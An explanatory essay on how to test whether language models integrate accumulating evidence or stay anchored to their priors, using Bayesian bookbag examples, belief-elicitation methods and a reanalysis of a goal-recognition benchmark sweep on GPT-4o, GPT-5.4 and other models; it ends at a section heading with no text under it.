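# Testing Whether Language Models Update on Accumulating Evidence or Keep to Their Priors

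## What it means for a model to update on evidence

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how text continues. People now also ask these models to predict other things, such as which illness a patient has, how an election will go, or what someone will do next. The evidence for these predictions often arrives one piece at a time. Sequential prediction is the task of giving an answer after each piece and revising it when the next one arrives.

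A model that gives a good answer after two observations may have inferred it from them, or it may have favoured that answer from the start because its training text covered the subject at length. Anyone who relies on the model needs to know which, because the usual answer will eventually be wrong in some case. It then matters whether twenty more observations would change the model's answer, and for the right reasons.

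Evidence integration means changing a prediction in the direction and by the amount that all the observations so far warrant. Prior anchoring means staying close to the starting prediction even though the observations warrant moving away from it. Probability theory gives "warrant" an exact meaning in both definitions.

### Bayes' rule as a sum

The prior is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before it sees any observations of the case. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the observations. The likelihood is the probability of seeing a given observation if a given answer were true. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each answer's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. When observations come in sequence, the posterior after one observation becomes the prior for the next, as Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward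 a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*.

With only two possible answers, A and B, the multiplication turns into addition. The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has about −2.2. In these terms Bayes' rule reads:

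$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \ln\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid A)}{P(\text{observation} \mid B)}$$

The last term is the weight of evidence, the change in log-odds that one observation produces. Alan Turing used this measure during the Second World War. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, published posthumously in 2015, he asks whether a man died of heart failure and assigns three facts about him weights of 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, a unit based on base-ten logarithms. The weights total 18.1, and the prior odds of one to four subtract 6, which leaves 12.1 in favour.

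Simple addition of this kind is valid only if the observations are independent given the correct answer. A second witness who only repeats what the first one told him adds no evidence, so a model that counts his testimony in full updates too far, even though it moves in the right direction.

### Two bags and four reasoners

In a simple example, someone has two bags of red and blue poker chips. One bag is 70% red and the other is 30% red. They pick a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draw chips from it one at a time, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The task is to judge from the draws which bag they picked.

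The log-odds start at 0. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to be drawn from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip adds ln(7/3), about 0.85, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. Only the surplus of reds over blues matters, so five reds and a blue justify the same belief as four reds. With a surplus of four, the log-odds are 3.39, which is a probability of 0.967 for the mostly red bag. This is the reference posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives for this prior and these observations.

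Four reasoners could respond differently to the same chips. The first follows the rule, the second always updates half as much as the rule requires, the third always updates twice as much, and the fourth ignores the chips.

| Surplus of reds | Follows Bayes' rule | Halves each update | Doubles each update | Ignores the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.604 | 0.845 | 0.5 |
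| 2 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.967 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.845 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.967 | above 0.999 | 0.5 |

The halving reasoner shows underreaction and the doubling one overreaction, meaning updates smaller or larger than the observations justify. From the first red chip on, though, both name the same bag as the reasoner who updates correctly. A report of 0.845 is correct at a surplus of two, too low at four and too high at one, so the number alone doesn't show which reasoner produced it. Underreaction also becomes harder to detect as evidence accumulates. Twenty draws from the mostly red bag yield a surplus of eight on average, and by then the halving reasoner has reached 0.967, which a tester would see little reason to question. Seeing how each reasoner got there requires readings at several points along the way, which an observation sweep provides.

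The fourth reasoner is easy to catch only because its prior was 0.5. If some hint about how people pick bags had led it to start at 0.99 for the mostly red bag, it would have done better than the halving reasoner in every row of the table without looking at a chip. A language model that knows its subject well may be in that position.

The task comes from psychology. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually moved less than Bayes' rule prescribes, and called this conservatism. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, reports answers between 0.80 and 0.90 where the rule gives more than 0.999. Multiplying each weight of evidence by a constant below one roughly fits most of those answers. In one experiment, the constant was below one half for eleven of fifteen students, so those eleven updated even less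 than the halving reasoner. Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), a reissue of a 1968 essay, estimates that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

People do not always update too little, though. The students in Edwards's 1965 report updated too much when each observation was very weak evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on human subjects, also found that people depart from Bayesian updating, but its subjects gave extra weight to informative signals that confirmed what they already believed, so no single constant can describe how they updated.

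### Why a strong prior is not an error

Only the prior changes if the bag is instead picked at random from 100 bags, 99 of them mostly blue and one mostly red. The prior probability of picking the mostly red bag is then 0.01, or −4.60 in log-odds. A surplus of four reds still adds 3.39, so the reference posterior is 0.23.

A model that still bets on a mostly blue bag after all those reds looks stubborn, and it is right. A model that halves its updates also bets on blue, at a probability of 0.05 for red, and it is anchored. The two began in the same place and gave the same answer. They differ only in how far they moved compared with how far they should have moved, which is why a charge of anchoring needs a standard of comparison. (How many new observations a belief is worth when a model revises it, its belief weight, is a separate matter.)

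Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) likewise note in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that a rational posterior exists only relative to some prior, so they set one prior and give it to every agent they compare. Without such a standard, a test should judge only the direction of an update. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday statements, each with an extra sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening it. Across fifteen model configurations, the stated probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Jhang declines to judge whether those moves were too small, because the annotators recorded only the direction in which each sentence should shift the probability.

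A standard for updating has to account for the reliability of the evidence as well as the prior. The halving reasoner gives exactly the answers of a perfect Bayesian who thinks the bags are about 60–40 rather than 70–30. Edwards noticed that his students behaved as though they did not believe what the experimenter had told them about the chips. Such disbelief is reasonable if the experimenter has a record of lying. A language model that discounts what a prompt asserts could be defended in the same way. To rule out this defence, a tester has to settle how reliable the observations are or find out how reliable the model takes them to be.

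### Reading a belief from a model

The reasoners so far have had probabilities that anyone could look up. A real model's probability has to be elicited, and the method of elicitation affects the result. Edwards had already found this effect in people. Students who showed their probabilities by dividing a hundred washers between two pegs behaved as though the 70–30 bags were 55–45. Students who instead moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds behaved as though the bags were 57–43, slightly closer to the true split.

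One method for language models is to read token probabilities. Before writing each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a model computes a probability for every token it could write. A tester can ask whether the chips come from bag A or bag B and read the probability of each letter. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the bookbag task to language models, uses this method. It repeats each question with the options in different positions, since models can favour a position regardless of which option is there. The method is harder to use when companies that sell models reveal only the few most probable tokens, as they typically do, or when an answer runs over several tokens.

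A worse problem is that the probability that a model writes an answer may differ from the probability it assigns to that answer being true. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a fair coin. Both gave "heads" a probability above 0.99, which is not good evidence that they expect coins always to land heads. The same problem arises with the bags. After one red chip, the probability that it came from the mostly red bag is 0.7, but that bag is always the best answer to "which bag?" A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.99 may be overreacting to the chip, or it may just be choosing the best answer.

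The obvious alternative is to ask the model to state a probability. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that this works on models whose token probabilities are hidden and lets the model reason first. But stated probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%. Jhang points out that if a model reports a prior of 100%, strengthening evidence can't raise it. Rounding also hides updates well below 100%, because the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is small in probability but equals almost three red chips in log-odds.

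Jhang's remedy was to ask for five weighted estimates instead of one. The share of answers at the extremes fell in all fifteen configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In some of them, however, the measured updates also shrank, by up to 13.7 points, even though the model and the evidence were the same.

A tester can also watch what a model chooses instead of relying on the probabilities it states. Plain choices carry little information. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a model picked a flight destination 300 times and named only two places, but gave 35 when asked once for a full distribution. Bets are more informative because the tester can set the probability above which a bet is worth taking. If that threshold is 0.9 for a bet on the mostly red bag, then after a surplus of four red draws the Bayesian accepts the bet, while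 the halving reasoner, at 0.845, declines it.

Older models could perform quite differently on different versions of a task. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on two versions of a task much like the one with the bags. The model fell 12.1% short of human performance when it had to make a choice and 21.9% short when it had to report a probability. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the response format may not fully explain the difference between the two results.

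Methods for measuring a model's beliefs don't reliably agree with one another. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those its tokens implied when it chose. Earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence disagree about which performs better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the comparison is set up. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. The test looks at cases where the model stated the same probability. If its choices still track the truth within that group, the model was using information that the stated probability left out.

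*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's stated probabilities are a useful measure of its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of hundreds of cases from medicine, social science and a game of hidden roles, then tested how well a single underlying degree of belief predicted all the answers. For the best models, one stated probability did more than 90% as well at this as all the other answers together, but it did much worse for weak models. A weak model that seems anchored to its prior may therefore just be reporting its beliefs badly.

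Reasoning modes, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also complicate every method. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the model's overall probability for an answer as an average over all the reasoning it might have written, weighted by how likely the model was to write each version. A single run shows only one version. When Smolin and Wilder drew several answers from each of several reasoning texts on the same case, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the texts. Suppose a model computes 0.967 for the bags in three of five runs and 0.845 in the other two. Its average of 0.918 would suggest mild underreaction, although most of its runs were exactly right.

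Token probabilities are also hard to interpret at the end of a reasoning text, because the model may just be copying a number it has already reached. Filbry and colleagues therefore use stated numbers for reasoning models and token probabilities for the others. This is sensible, but any gap they find between the two kinds of model could come partly from the different ways of eliciting their estimates.

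## Showing a model more and more of an agent's plan

A good observation sweep needs a task in which evidence arrives piece by piece and the tester already knows the answer. Inferring an agent's goal as it carries out a plan is such a task, because each action is a new observation and the goal has usually become obvious by the last one. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of sweep on four language models in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. They concluded that two of the models use additional evidence, while GPT-4o keeps to its initial belief. Their results support the conclusion about the two models fairly well, but the support for the one about GPT-4o is much weaker than it first appears.

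### Recognising a goal from actions

Goal recognition means working out, from a sequence of an agent's actions, which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues mention human-robot interaction, tutoring systems and surveillance as applications in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*. The standard benchmarks come from automated planning, the branch of AI that works on the inverse problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

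Planning researchers describe problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take the action) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). A PDDL problem adds the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. In Blocks World, a classic domain, a robot hand moves lettered blocks around a table. To pick up block C, the hand must be empty and C must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds C and can't pick up anything else until it puts C down. A goal is a list of facts. For example, "C is clear, C is on U, U is on T, T is on the table" describes a tower that spells CUT from top to bottom.

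The spelling task comes from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), which used English words as the candidate goals. Its method keeps a goal only if some shortest plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. In one example, the candidates are YEAR, YEAST and TRAY, and the agent takes block T off the pile and later picks it up from the table. The method keeps only TRAY, because YEAR has no T, and in YEAST the T is the bottom block and could have stayed on the table.

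A recogniser often sees only part of a plan. If the full plan has *m* actions and the recogniser sees *k* of them, the observation percentage is 100 × *k*/*m*. The observed actions keep their order, but there may be gaps anywhere, so a 10% sample of a ten-action plan could be an action from the middle or the last one, not necessarily the first.

Many goals remain possible early in a plan. With 10% of the plan observed, Ramírez and Geffner's exact method left an average of 10.3 candidate words out of 20.3. It left 3.7 with 30% observed and 1.2 with the whole plan observed. A recogniser that returns ten possible goals after a single action may therefore be exactly right.

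This method only filters the goals. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, went on to rank them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha \, P(O \mid G) \, P(G)$$

Here *G* is a goal, *O* is the observed sequence, *P(G)* is the prior and α is the rescaling factor. The likelihood comes from the assumption that agents prefer cheap plans. Let Δ be the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that includes the observed actions, minus the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that doesn't. Then

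$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta \Delta}$$

where the positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The further out of its way an agent would have to go to produce these actions while pursuing *G*, the more the actions count against *G*.

They illustrate this with an agent that wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations with equal priors. Up to step 3, the most likely destinations are A, B and C. After step 7 they are C and D, and after step 11 only E, the agent's actual destination, is left. After step 6, Δ is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C. If β is 1, C is then about seven and a half times as likely as A. So goal recognition has a reference posterior if we accept this model of how agents choose their plans.

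### The landmark method

Running a planner for every candidate goal is slow. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, found a much faster way, and Gusmão and colleagues use it as their baseline. A landmark of a goal is something that no plan for that goal can avoid. It may be an action that every such plan includes, or a fact that every such plan makes true at some point. To put R on E, for instance, the hand must at some moment hold R while E is clear. The method works out the landmarks of each goal once, then scores the goal by the share of them that turn up in the observations:

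$$\text{score}(G, O) = \frac{|\{\, l \in L(G) : l \in O \,\}|}{|L(G)|}$$

*L(G)* is the set of landmarks for goal *G*. The method returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie. In a worked example from Pereira and colleagues, the candidate goals are RED, BED and SAD, and the observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D. By then the agent has reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED (60%), 5 of 10 for BED (50%) and 5 of 11 for SAD (45%), so the method returns RED.

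Scores can't fall as observations accumulate, because a landmark stays counted once the agent has reached it. The true goal's score rises the most, since the agent eventually completes the plan for that goal, while other goals gain only from landmarks they share with it. The method's accuracy therefore tends to rise with more evidence. Pereira and colleagues also prove that when the whole plan is observed, the true goal always has the highest score, possibly tied with others, provided that no candidate goal contains another.

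Unlike Bayes' rule, the landmark method uses no priors or likelihoods, and it usually returns a single goal even when there is little evidence. It can also favor a goal for reasons other than the agent's observed moves. In the worked example, the two observed moves fit RED and BED equally well, since both words need E on D. The method picks RED only because more of RED's landmarks already held before the agent moved.

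### The sweep and its results

Gusmão and colleagues took their problems from four domains of a public benchmark. They chose the domains to differ in difficulty, as these averages show:

| Domain | What the agent does | Candidate goals | Actions in a full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Moves around a campus as a student busy with some activity | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Blocks World | Stacks lettered blocks | 20.3 | 14.5 |
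| Driverlog | Delivers packages with drivers and trucks | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Moves containers into a required order with cranes and robots | 7.3 | 51.9 |

The sweep shows models 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of a plan. For each level below 100%, the benchmark includes each action of a plan with that probability, with up to three draws per plan. This gives 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at the full level, where a plan can appear only once. A plan's 30% sample does not necessarily contain its 10% sample. Each problem was a separate prompt, so the models never had to revise an earlier answer. The sweep therefore tests how well a model uses a longer list of observations, which differs slightly from testing whether it revises its answer as evidence arrives.

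The prompt contains the PDDL domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the list of observed actions. The model has to give every goal a likelihood score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the highest-scoring goal, or goals if there is a tie, and then explain its reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues put the scores first so that the explanation could not influence them.

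The answers are scored on three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal is in the set the model returns. Spread is the average number of goals in that set. Precision is the average of a score given to each problem, which is one divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and zero if it isn't. A model that returns four goals on a problem, one of them correct, scores 100% for accuracy and 0.25 for precision on that problem.

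The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, both commercial products of OpenAI, and two that anyone can download and run, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. None of the four is among the newest models any longer, so the results can't show what current ones would do. Accuracy over all four domains, in per cent, came out as follows:

| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
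| Landmark method | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Qwen's row is best left out of any discussion of updating because it mostly reflects how often the model managed to produce an answer in the required form. Qwen often returned nothing after writing thousands of tokens, or returned a fragment such as "You put x on table." Its accuracy in Campus was 100% at the 70% level and zero at the full level, which makes no sense as a response to evidence. It could be quite accurate when it did answer. On complete plans in Dock-Worker Robots, it named the right goal in 19 of 28 problems, and its low spread there implies that it gave at most 23 answers in all. Gusmão and colleagues also blame output-format failures.

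### A floor and a slope

Before running the experiment, Gusmão and colleagues expected that a model familiar with a domain would predict goals somewhat accurately from little evidence, because it already has beliefs about which goals are likely. If it relies only on those beliefs, its predictions will stay roughly constant as the evidence grows. Accuracy at the 10% level therefore measures domain familiarity, which they call a floor, and the slope of the accuracy curve from there measures evidence integration.

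On this reading, GPT-OSS-20B integrates evidence well and GPT-5.4 does so partially. GPT-4o starts with a respectable score but does not improve as it is shown more of the plan. It matches the landmark method at 10% of the plan and ends 54 points behind. Gusmão and colleagues describe this as the retrieval of world knowledge "masquerading as goal recognition". In their terms, GPT-4o has good knowledge of Blocks World but lacks the ability to integrate evidence.

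They also read the models' explanations for Blocks World problems and found different faults in each model's. GPT-4o's explanations often contradict its scores. After seeing only the agent put down block D, it wrote that none of the candidate goals specifically involves D, although several do, and gave them all the same score. In another problem, after seeing 70% of the plan, it worked out that A must end up on W, then gave the tower MOW a score of 1.0, even though MOW needs O on W.

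GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out where the blocks would be after the observed actions and counted how many facts of each goal already held. This works if the last observed action is near the end of the plan. In one problem at the 10% level, it chose ASH because all four facts of ASH were true, but that tower was only a stage on the way to something else. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. It saw a complete plan that built CUT and wrote that every fact of CUT now held, but it chose CURT because it assumed the agent was still building. The agent would have to take its tower apart to get from CUT to CURT.

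GPT-5.4 was better than the other models at reasoning about missing actions, but it was also quick to commit to an answer. In one case it had seen only two moves, the first of which put O on W. It narrowed the possible goals to four that have O on W, including the correct one, but then chose PAW, which does not have O on W.

These examples are useful as a catalogue of errors, but they show little about how the models arrived at their scores, because each explanation comes after the scores and may have had no part in producing them. Gusmão and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the explanations post-hoc. They also write that none of the models reliably improves as evidence accumulates, which is hard to reconcile with a curve for GPT-OSS-20B that rises at every level.

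### Flat accuracy and shrinking answers

GPT-4o's accuracy starts at 44.3%, falls to 31.9%, and ends at 44.8%. The claim that it ignores evidence is based on the first and last figures, which Gusmão and colleagues describe as a range of less than one point. Those figures are close partly because the mix of problems changes. Campus problems, which GPT-4o always gets right, make up 3% of the problems at the 10% level and 9% at the full level. If the mix had stayed the same, GPT-4o would have finished at about 41%.

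More importantly, accuracy means something different at 10% of the plan than at 100%. An answer counts as correct if the returned set includes the true goal, and GPT-4o returned 4.1 goals on average at 10% and 1.8 at 100%. A larger set is more likely to include the true goal by chance. Comparing each accuracy with what random sets of the same size would score shows how much this matters. That chance score is roughly the average number of goals returned divided by the average number of candidate goals. It is this reference's own calculation and only approximate, because it divides one rounded average by another.

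| Recogniser | Accuracy at 10% | Random sets of that size | Accuracy at 100% | Random sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | about 12 | 98.8 | about 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | about 40 | 96.9 | about 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | about 33 | 78.5 | about 14 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | about 32 | 44.8 | about 18 |

With 10% of the plan shown, GPT-4o and the landmark method have the same accuracy, but GPT-4o does not perform as well. The landmark method names little more than one goal per answer, whereas random sets as large as GPT-4o's would earn nearly three quarters of its score. The accuracy floor that Gusmão and colleagues attribute to world knowledge comes largely from ties between goals.

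Broken down by domain, GPT-4o's results look like this. Each cell gives the value at 10% and then at 100%, again with approximate chance levels:

| Domain | Accuracy | Random sets of that size | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 43.5 → 41.3 | 26 → 10 | 14.1 → 26.2 |
| Driverlog | 45.2 → 46.4 | 38 → 18 | 16.9 → 35.7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 35.7 → 25.0 | 32 → 26 | 16.3 → 13.1 |
| Campus | 100 → 100 | 95 → 55 | 53.3 → 96.7 |

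In Blocks World, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changes while its average answer shrinks from 5.3 goals to 2.0. Gusmão and colleagues say that its precision rises solely because its spread falls. That is arithmetically correct, but a model can narrow its answers and keep its accuracy only if it drops wrong goals and keeps the right one. If GPT-4o had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 43.5% to about 16%. It fell only to 41.3%, or 38 of 92 problems, where random guessing would get about nine right.

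Precision is the easier measure to use here because random guessing has the same precision on average for any set size. A random set that is twice as large is twice as likely to contain the true goal, but scores half as much when it does. With about 20 candidates, guessing scores about 5% at every level. GPT-4o's precision in Blocks World is 14, 14, 20, 18 and 26% over the five levels. It doesn't improve between 10 and 30% of the plan, and improves slowly and unevenly after that.

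Campus has only two candidate goals, so we can work out from the precision figures how often GPT-4o returned one goal and how often it returned both. With 10% of the plan, it returned both goals in 14 of 15 problems and a single goal in one. It returned a single goal in 5 problems at 30%, in 9 at 50%, and in 14 with the full plan. Every single-goal answer was correct. This looks much more like a model waiting for evidence and then using it than one relying on world knowledge alone. Gusmão and colleagues take the constant 100% accuracy as a sign that world knowledge alone is enough in so small a domain, but then GPT-4o would have had no reason to return both goals in 14 problems at the 10% level and narrow its answers only as it saw more of the plan.

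A perfect recogniser would produce the same flat line. On 15 Blocks World problems at each level, Ramírez and Geffner's Bayesian method with an optimal planner always included the true goal among those it returned, so its accuracy stayed at 100%. Its learning showed only in the spread, the average number of goals it returned, which fell from 6 to 3.3, 2.2, 1.3 and finally 1.1 as it saw more of the plan.

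That comparison also makes GPT-4o's wide answers look more reasonable. It returned 5.3 goals after one or two actions, which is close to what the exact method does on similar, though not identical, problems. Gusmão and colleagues treat high spread on sparse evidence as a failure that the language models share, but GPT-4o's mistake was in which goals it picked, because its sets contained the true goal less than half the time.

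The same correction explains the dip in GPT-5.4's curve. In Blocks World, its accuracy fell from 53% at the 10% level to 37% at 30%, while its average answer shrank from 6.4 goals to 2.5. Its precision rose from 12% to 19% between those levels, and then to 27%, 40% and 60% at later ones. GPT-5.4 was learning from the observations all along, but at 30% it was narrowing its answers faster than the evidence justified.

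Dock-Worker Robots is the only domain where GPT-4o showed no sign of using the evidence. With about seven candidates, guessing has a precision of around 14%, and GPT-4o's precision was between 13 and 19% at every level. It found the true goal in 7 of 28 complete plans, which is what chance would give. It also showed no sign of useful world knowledge here, so "high floor, flat slope" is the wrong description. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o couldn't track the containers' positions through some fifty moves.

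GPT-4o is still not a good recogniser. In Blocks World its precision rises only from 14 to 26%, while the landmark method's rises from 38 to 86% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 20 to 95%. But a model that extracts a little from each observation has a different problem from one that is anchored to its prior. It may need to track the effects of actions better, whereas an anchored model needs to put less weight on its prior.

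### The prior that nobody measured

The sweep has no 0% level, so it never measured any model's prior. Its lowest level, 10%, already shows an average of 1.8 actions in Blocks World and 5.7 in Dock-Worker Robots, and a single action can be enough to identify the goal. When GPT-5.4 saw the agent put P on A, it found only one goal with P on A among about twenty, and that goal was correct. Accuracy at 10% therefore reflects the prior, the evidence and the allowance for ties. Running the same prompts with an empty list of actions would have measured the prior separately. At the reported price of one or two cents a problem, this would have cost about three dollars per commercial model for all 163 plans.

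World knowledge also seems unlikely to give a model reason to expect one stack of blocks over another. One list of candidates includes both POWER and COWER. A model trained on English text has certainly seen "power" more often, and might lean towards it if it noticed that the towers spell words. That would help only if the hidden goals in the benchmark were mostly common words. Ramírez and Geffner gave all goals equal priors in their tests, and no other choice seems better for someone who knows blocks but hasn't yet seen a move.

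A model's knowledge of Blocks World is about how the actions work. It includes the facts that the hand holds one block at a time and that an agent building CUT has to put U on T before C can go on U. In Bayes' rule this knowledge belongs to the likelihoods, which determine how much each observation should count for each goal, so it has no effect until there is an observation. Domain familiarity should therefore make the curve steeper in Blocks World, whereas Gusmão and colleagues expect it to raise the starting point. In Campus or Driverlog a model might have a prior about what students or delivery drivers want, but GPT-4o's many ties in Campus show no sign of one.

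If GPT-4o does have fixed preferences, they may come from the order of the goals in the prompt. Gusmão and colleagues report that it strongly tends to choose the first goal on the list, and that all the models neglect goals in the middle. A preference for the first position would look just like a prior that doesn't update, since it stays the same whatever the agent does. The researchers recommend varying the order of the goals in future tests. Until someone does, getting the same answer every time wouldn't show that the model was relying on world knowledge.

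The slope also has problems. The prompt describes the observations as a list of actions the agent performed, and never mentions that some may be missing. With gaps, the list often looks impossible. For example, the agent may appear to pick up E and then pick up C while still holding E. In one such case, Qwen labelled the sequence invalid and stopped. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored the conflict, and at least once it responded that nothing could be inferred and gave all 21 goals the same score. Treating the observations as unreliable may be reasonable, given the prompt.

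At the 100% level, the list of actions has no gaps and most of the uncertainty about the goal is gone. The last action leaves the blocks in a state that satisfies the true goal, so a model can carry out the plan step by step and check which goal matches. GPT-OSS-20B's habit of counting satisfied facts is the right procedure here. This level tests whether a model can keep track of the blocks and requires hardly any weighing of evidence. GPT-5.4's accuracy rises most at this level, from 55.0 to 78.5%. Some of that rise surely comes from the extra actions, and some may come from the list being easier to follow without gaps. The range from 10 to 70% is a cleaner test of evidence integration, and GPT-OSS-20B's precision in Blocks World still triples there, from 20 to 63%.

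GPT-OSS-20B also had an advantage, because it must have done most of its work before writing any scores, which the order of the prompt was supposed to prevent. It produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem, against about 900 for GPT-4o, although both had to fill in the same short form. The contrast between the two models could therefore be due as much to thinking time as to any difference in how they treat evidence. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o would do better if it reasoned first.

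They ran each problem only once per model and give no error bars. The large differences, such as GPT-OSS-20B's lead over GPT-4o on complete plans, are too big to be luck. Small differences in Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots could be luck, because the full level there has only 28 plans, and at the partial levels up to three problems come from the same plan.

Two further analyses would test prior anchoring more directly without a new experiment. The first would compare a model's answers to the same plan at successive levels. An anchored model should keep giving the same goal, while a model that has lost track of the blocks should switch between goals, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show. The second would use the likelihood scores. Models were prompted to give a probability for every goal, but the three measures use only the goals tied for the highest probability.

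The scores may be poor probabilities. GPT-OSS-20B found a perfect match with ASH but gave that goal only 0.109, because it divided each goal's share of matching facts by the total of those shares for all the goals. Still, the scores can show learning that accuracy misses. If a model raised the true goal from 0.05 to 0.30 while another goal stayed ahead, it would have learned a good deal from the agent's actions, but its accuracy on that problem would be zero both times.

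## When an accuracy curve misleads

GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat in the goal-recognition sweep even though the model was using some of what it saw. Any observation sweep can mislead in this way, because accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. Small constructed cases, where we know exactly how the reasoner works, show clearly that a curve can rise without the model accumulating evidence, or stay flat without the model being anchored to its prior.

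### Right answers from updates of the wrong size

In the two-bag example, the reasoners that halve, match and double the correct update name the same bag after every draw, so their accuracy curves are identical. Each is right 70% of the time after one chip, 78% after three, 84% after five and 90% after nine. The curves don't show that the reasoner that halves the update needs twice the surplus it should to reach any given confidence.

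The curves coincide only because the prior is even. If there are 99 mostly blue bags to one mostly red, it takes a surplus of six reds to make the mostly red bag the better bet. The halving reasoner doesn't switch until the surplus reaches eleven, while the doubling one switches at three. Accuracy can then reveal the wrong update size, but only in cases that fall between those switching points, and a benchmark may contain few of them. Samanta and colleagues found such errors when they had language models predict coin flips. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

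### Rising accuracy from a single observation

Suppose an agent has ten possible goals and its last action alone reveals which one it is pursuing. The test keeps each action with probability *q*, as the benchmark behind the goal-recognition sweep does. A model looks for the last action, names the goal if it finds it, and otherwise guesses:

$$\text{accuracy} = q + \frac{1-q}{10}$$

At the five usual levels this gives 19, 37, 55, 73 and 100%. Accuracy rises more steadily than it did for GPT-5.4, even though this model never combines two observations. Precision corrects for ties but has the same problem. If the model returns all ten goals instead of guessing, its accuracy is 100% at every level and its precision is again 19, 37, 55, 73 and 100%.

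If the earlier actions are useless, no model could do better. But a model would produce the same curve if the earlier actions were informative and it ignored them. A tester can check for this in the existing results by separating the cases in which the model saw the last action from those in which it didn't. The one-observation model scores 100% when it sees the last action and 10% when it doesn't, however many other actions it sees. A model that accumulates evidence should improve with more actions even when the last one is missing.

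Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with people and animals who watch a noisy display and judge, for example, whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Accuracy improves with viewing time, which many researchers took as a sign that the viewer adds up evidence. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated a viewer who responds to the first moment of motion that crosses a threshold, without adding up evidence, and guesses if none does. The simulated viewer's accuracy still rose with viewing time, because it had to guess less often on longer displays, and a standard model of accumulation fitted the data closely.

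Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, replied that experimenters can separate the two strategies if they control each piece of evidence. They looked at trials in which the strongest single piece pointed one way and the total pointed the other. These trials made up only 2.6% of one monkey's data and 5.5% of another's, but there were more than 1,800 for each animal, and both sided with the total more often than not. The same test is easy to apply to language models. Suppose one observation favours answer A by 2.0 in log-odds and four others favour B by 0.7 each. The total favours B by 0.8, a probability of 0.69, but a model that relies only on the strongest observation will answer A.

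### Flat accuracy from a model that updates

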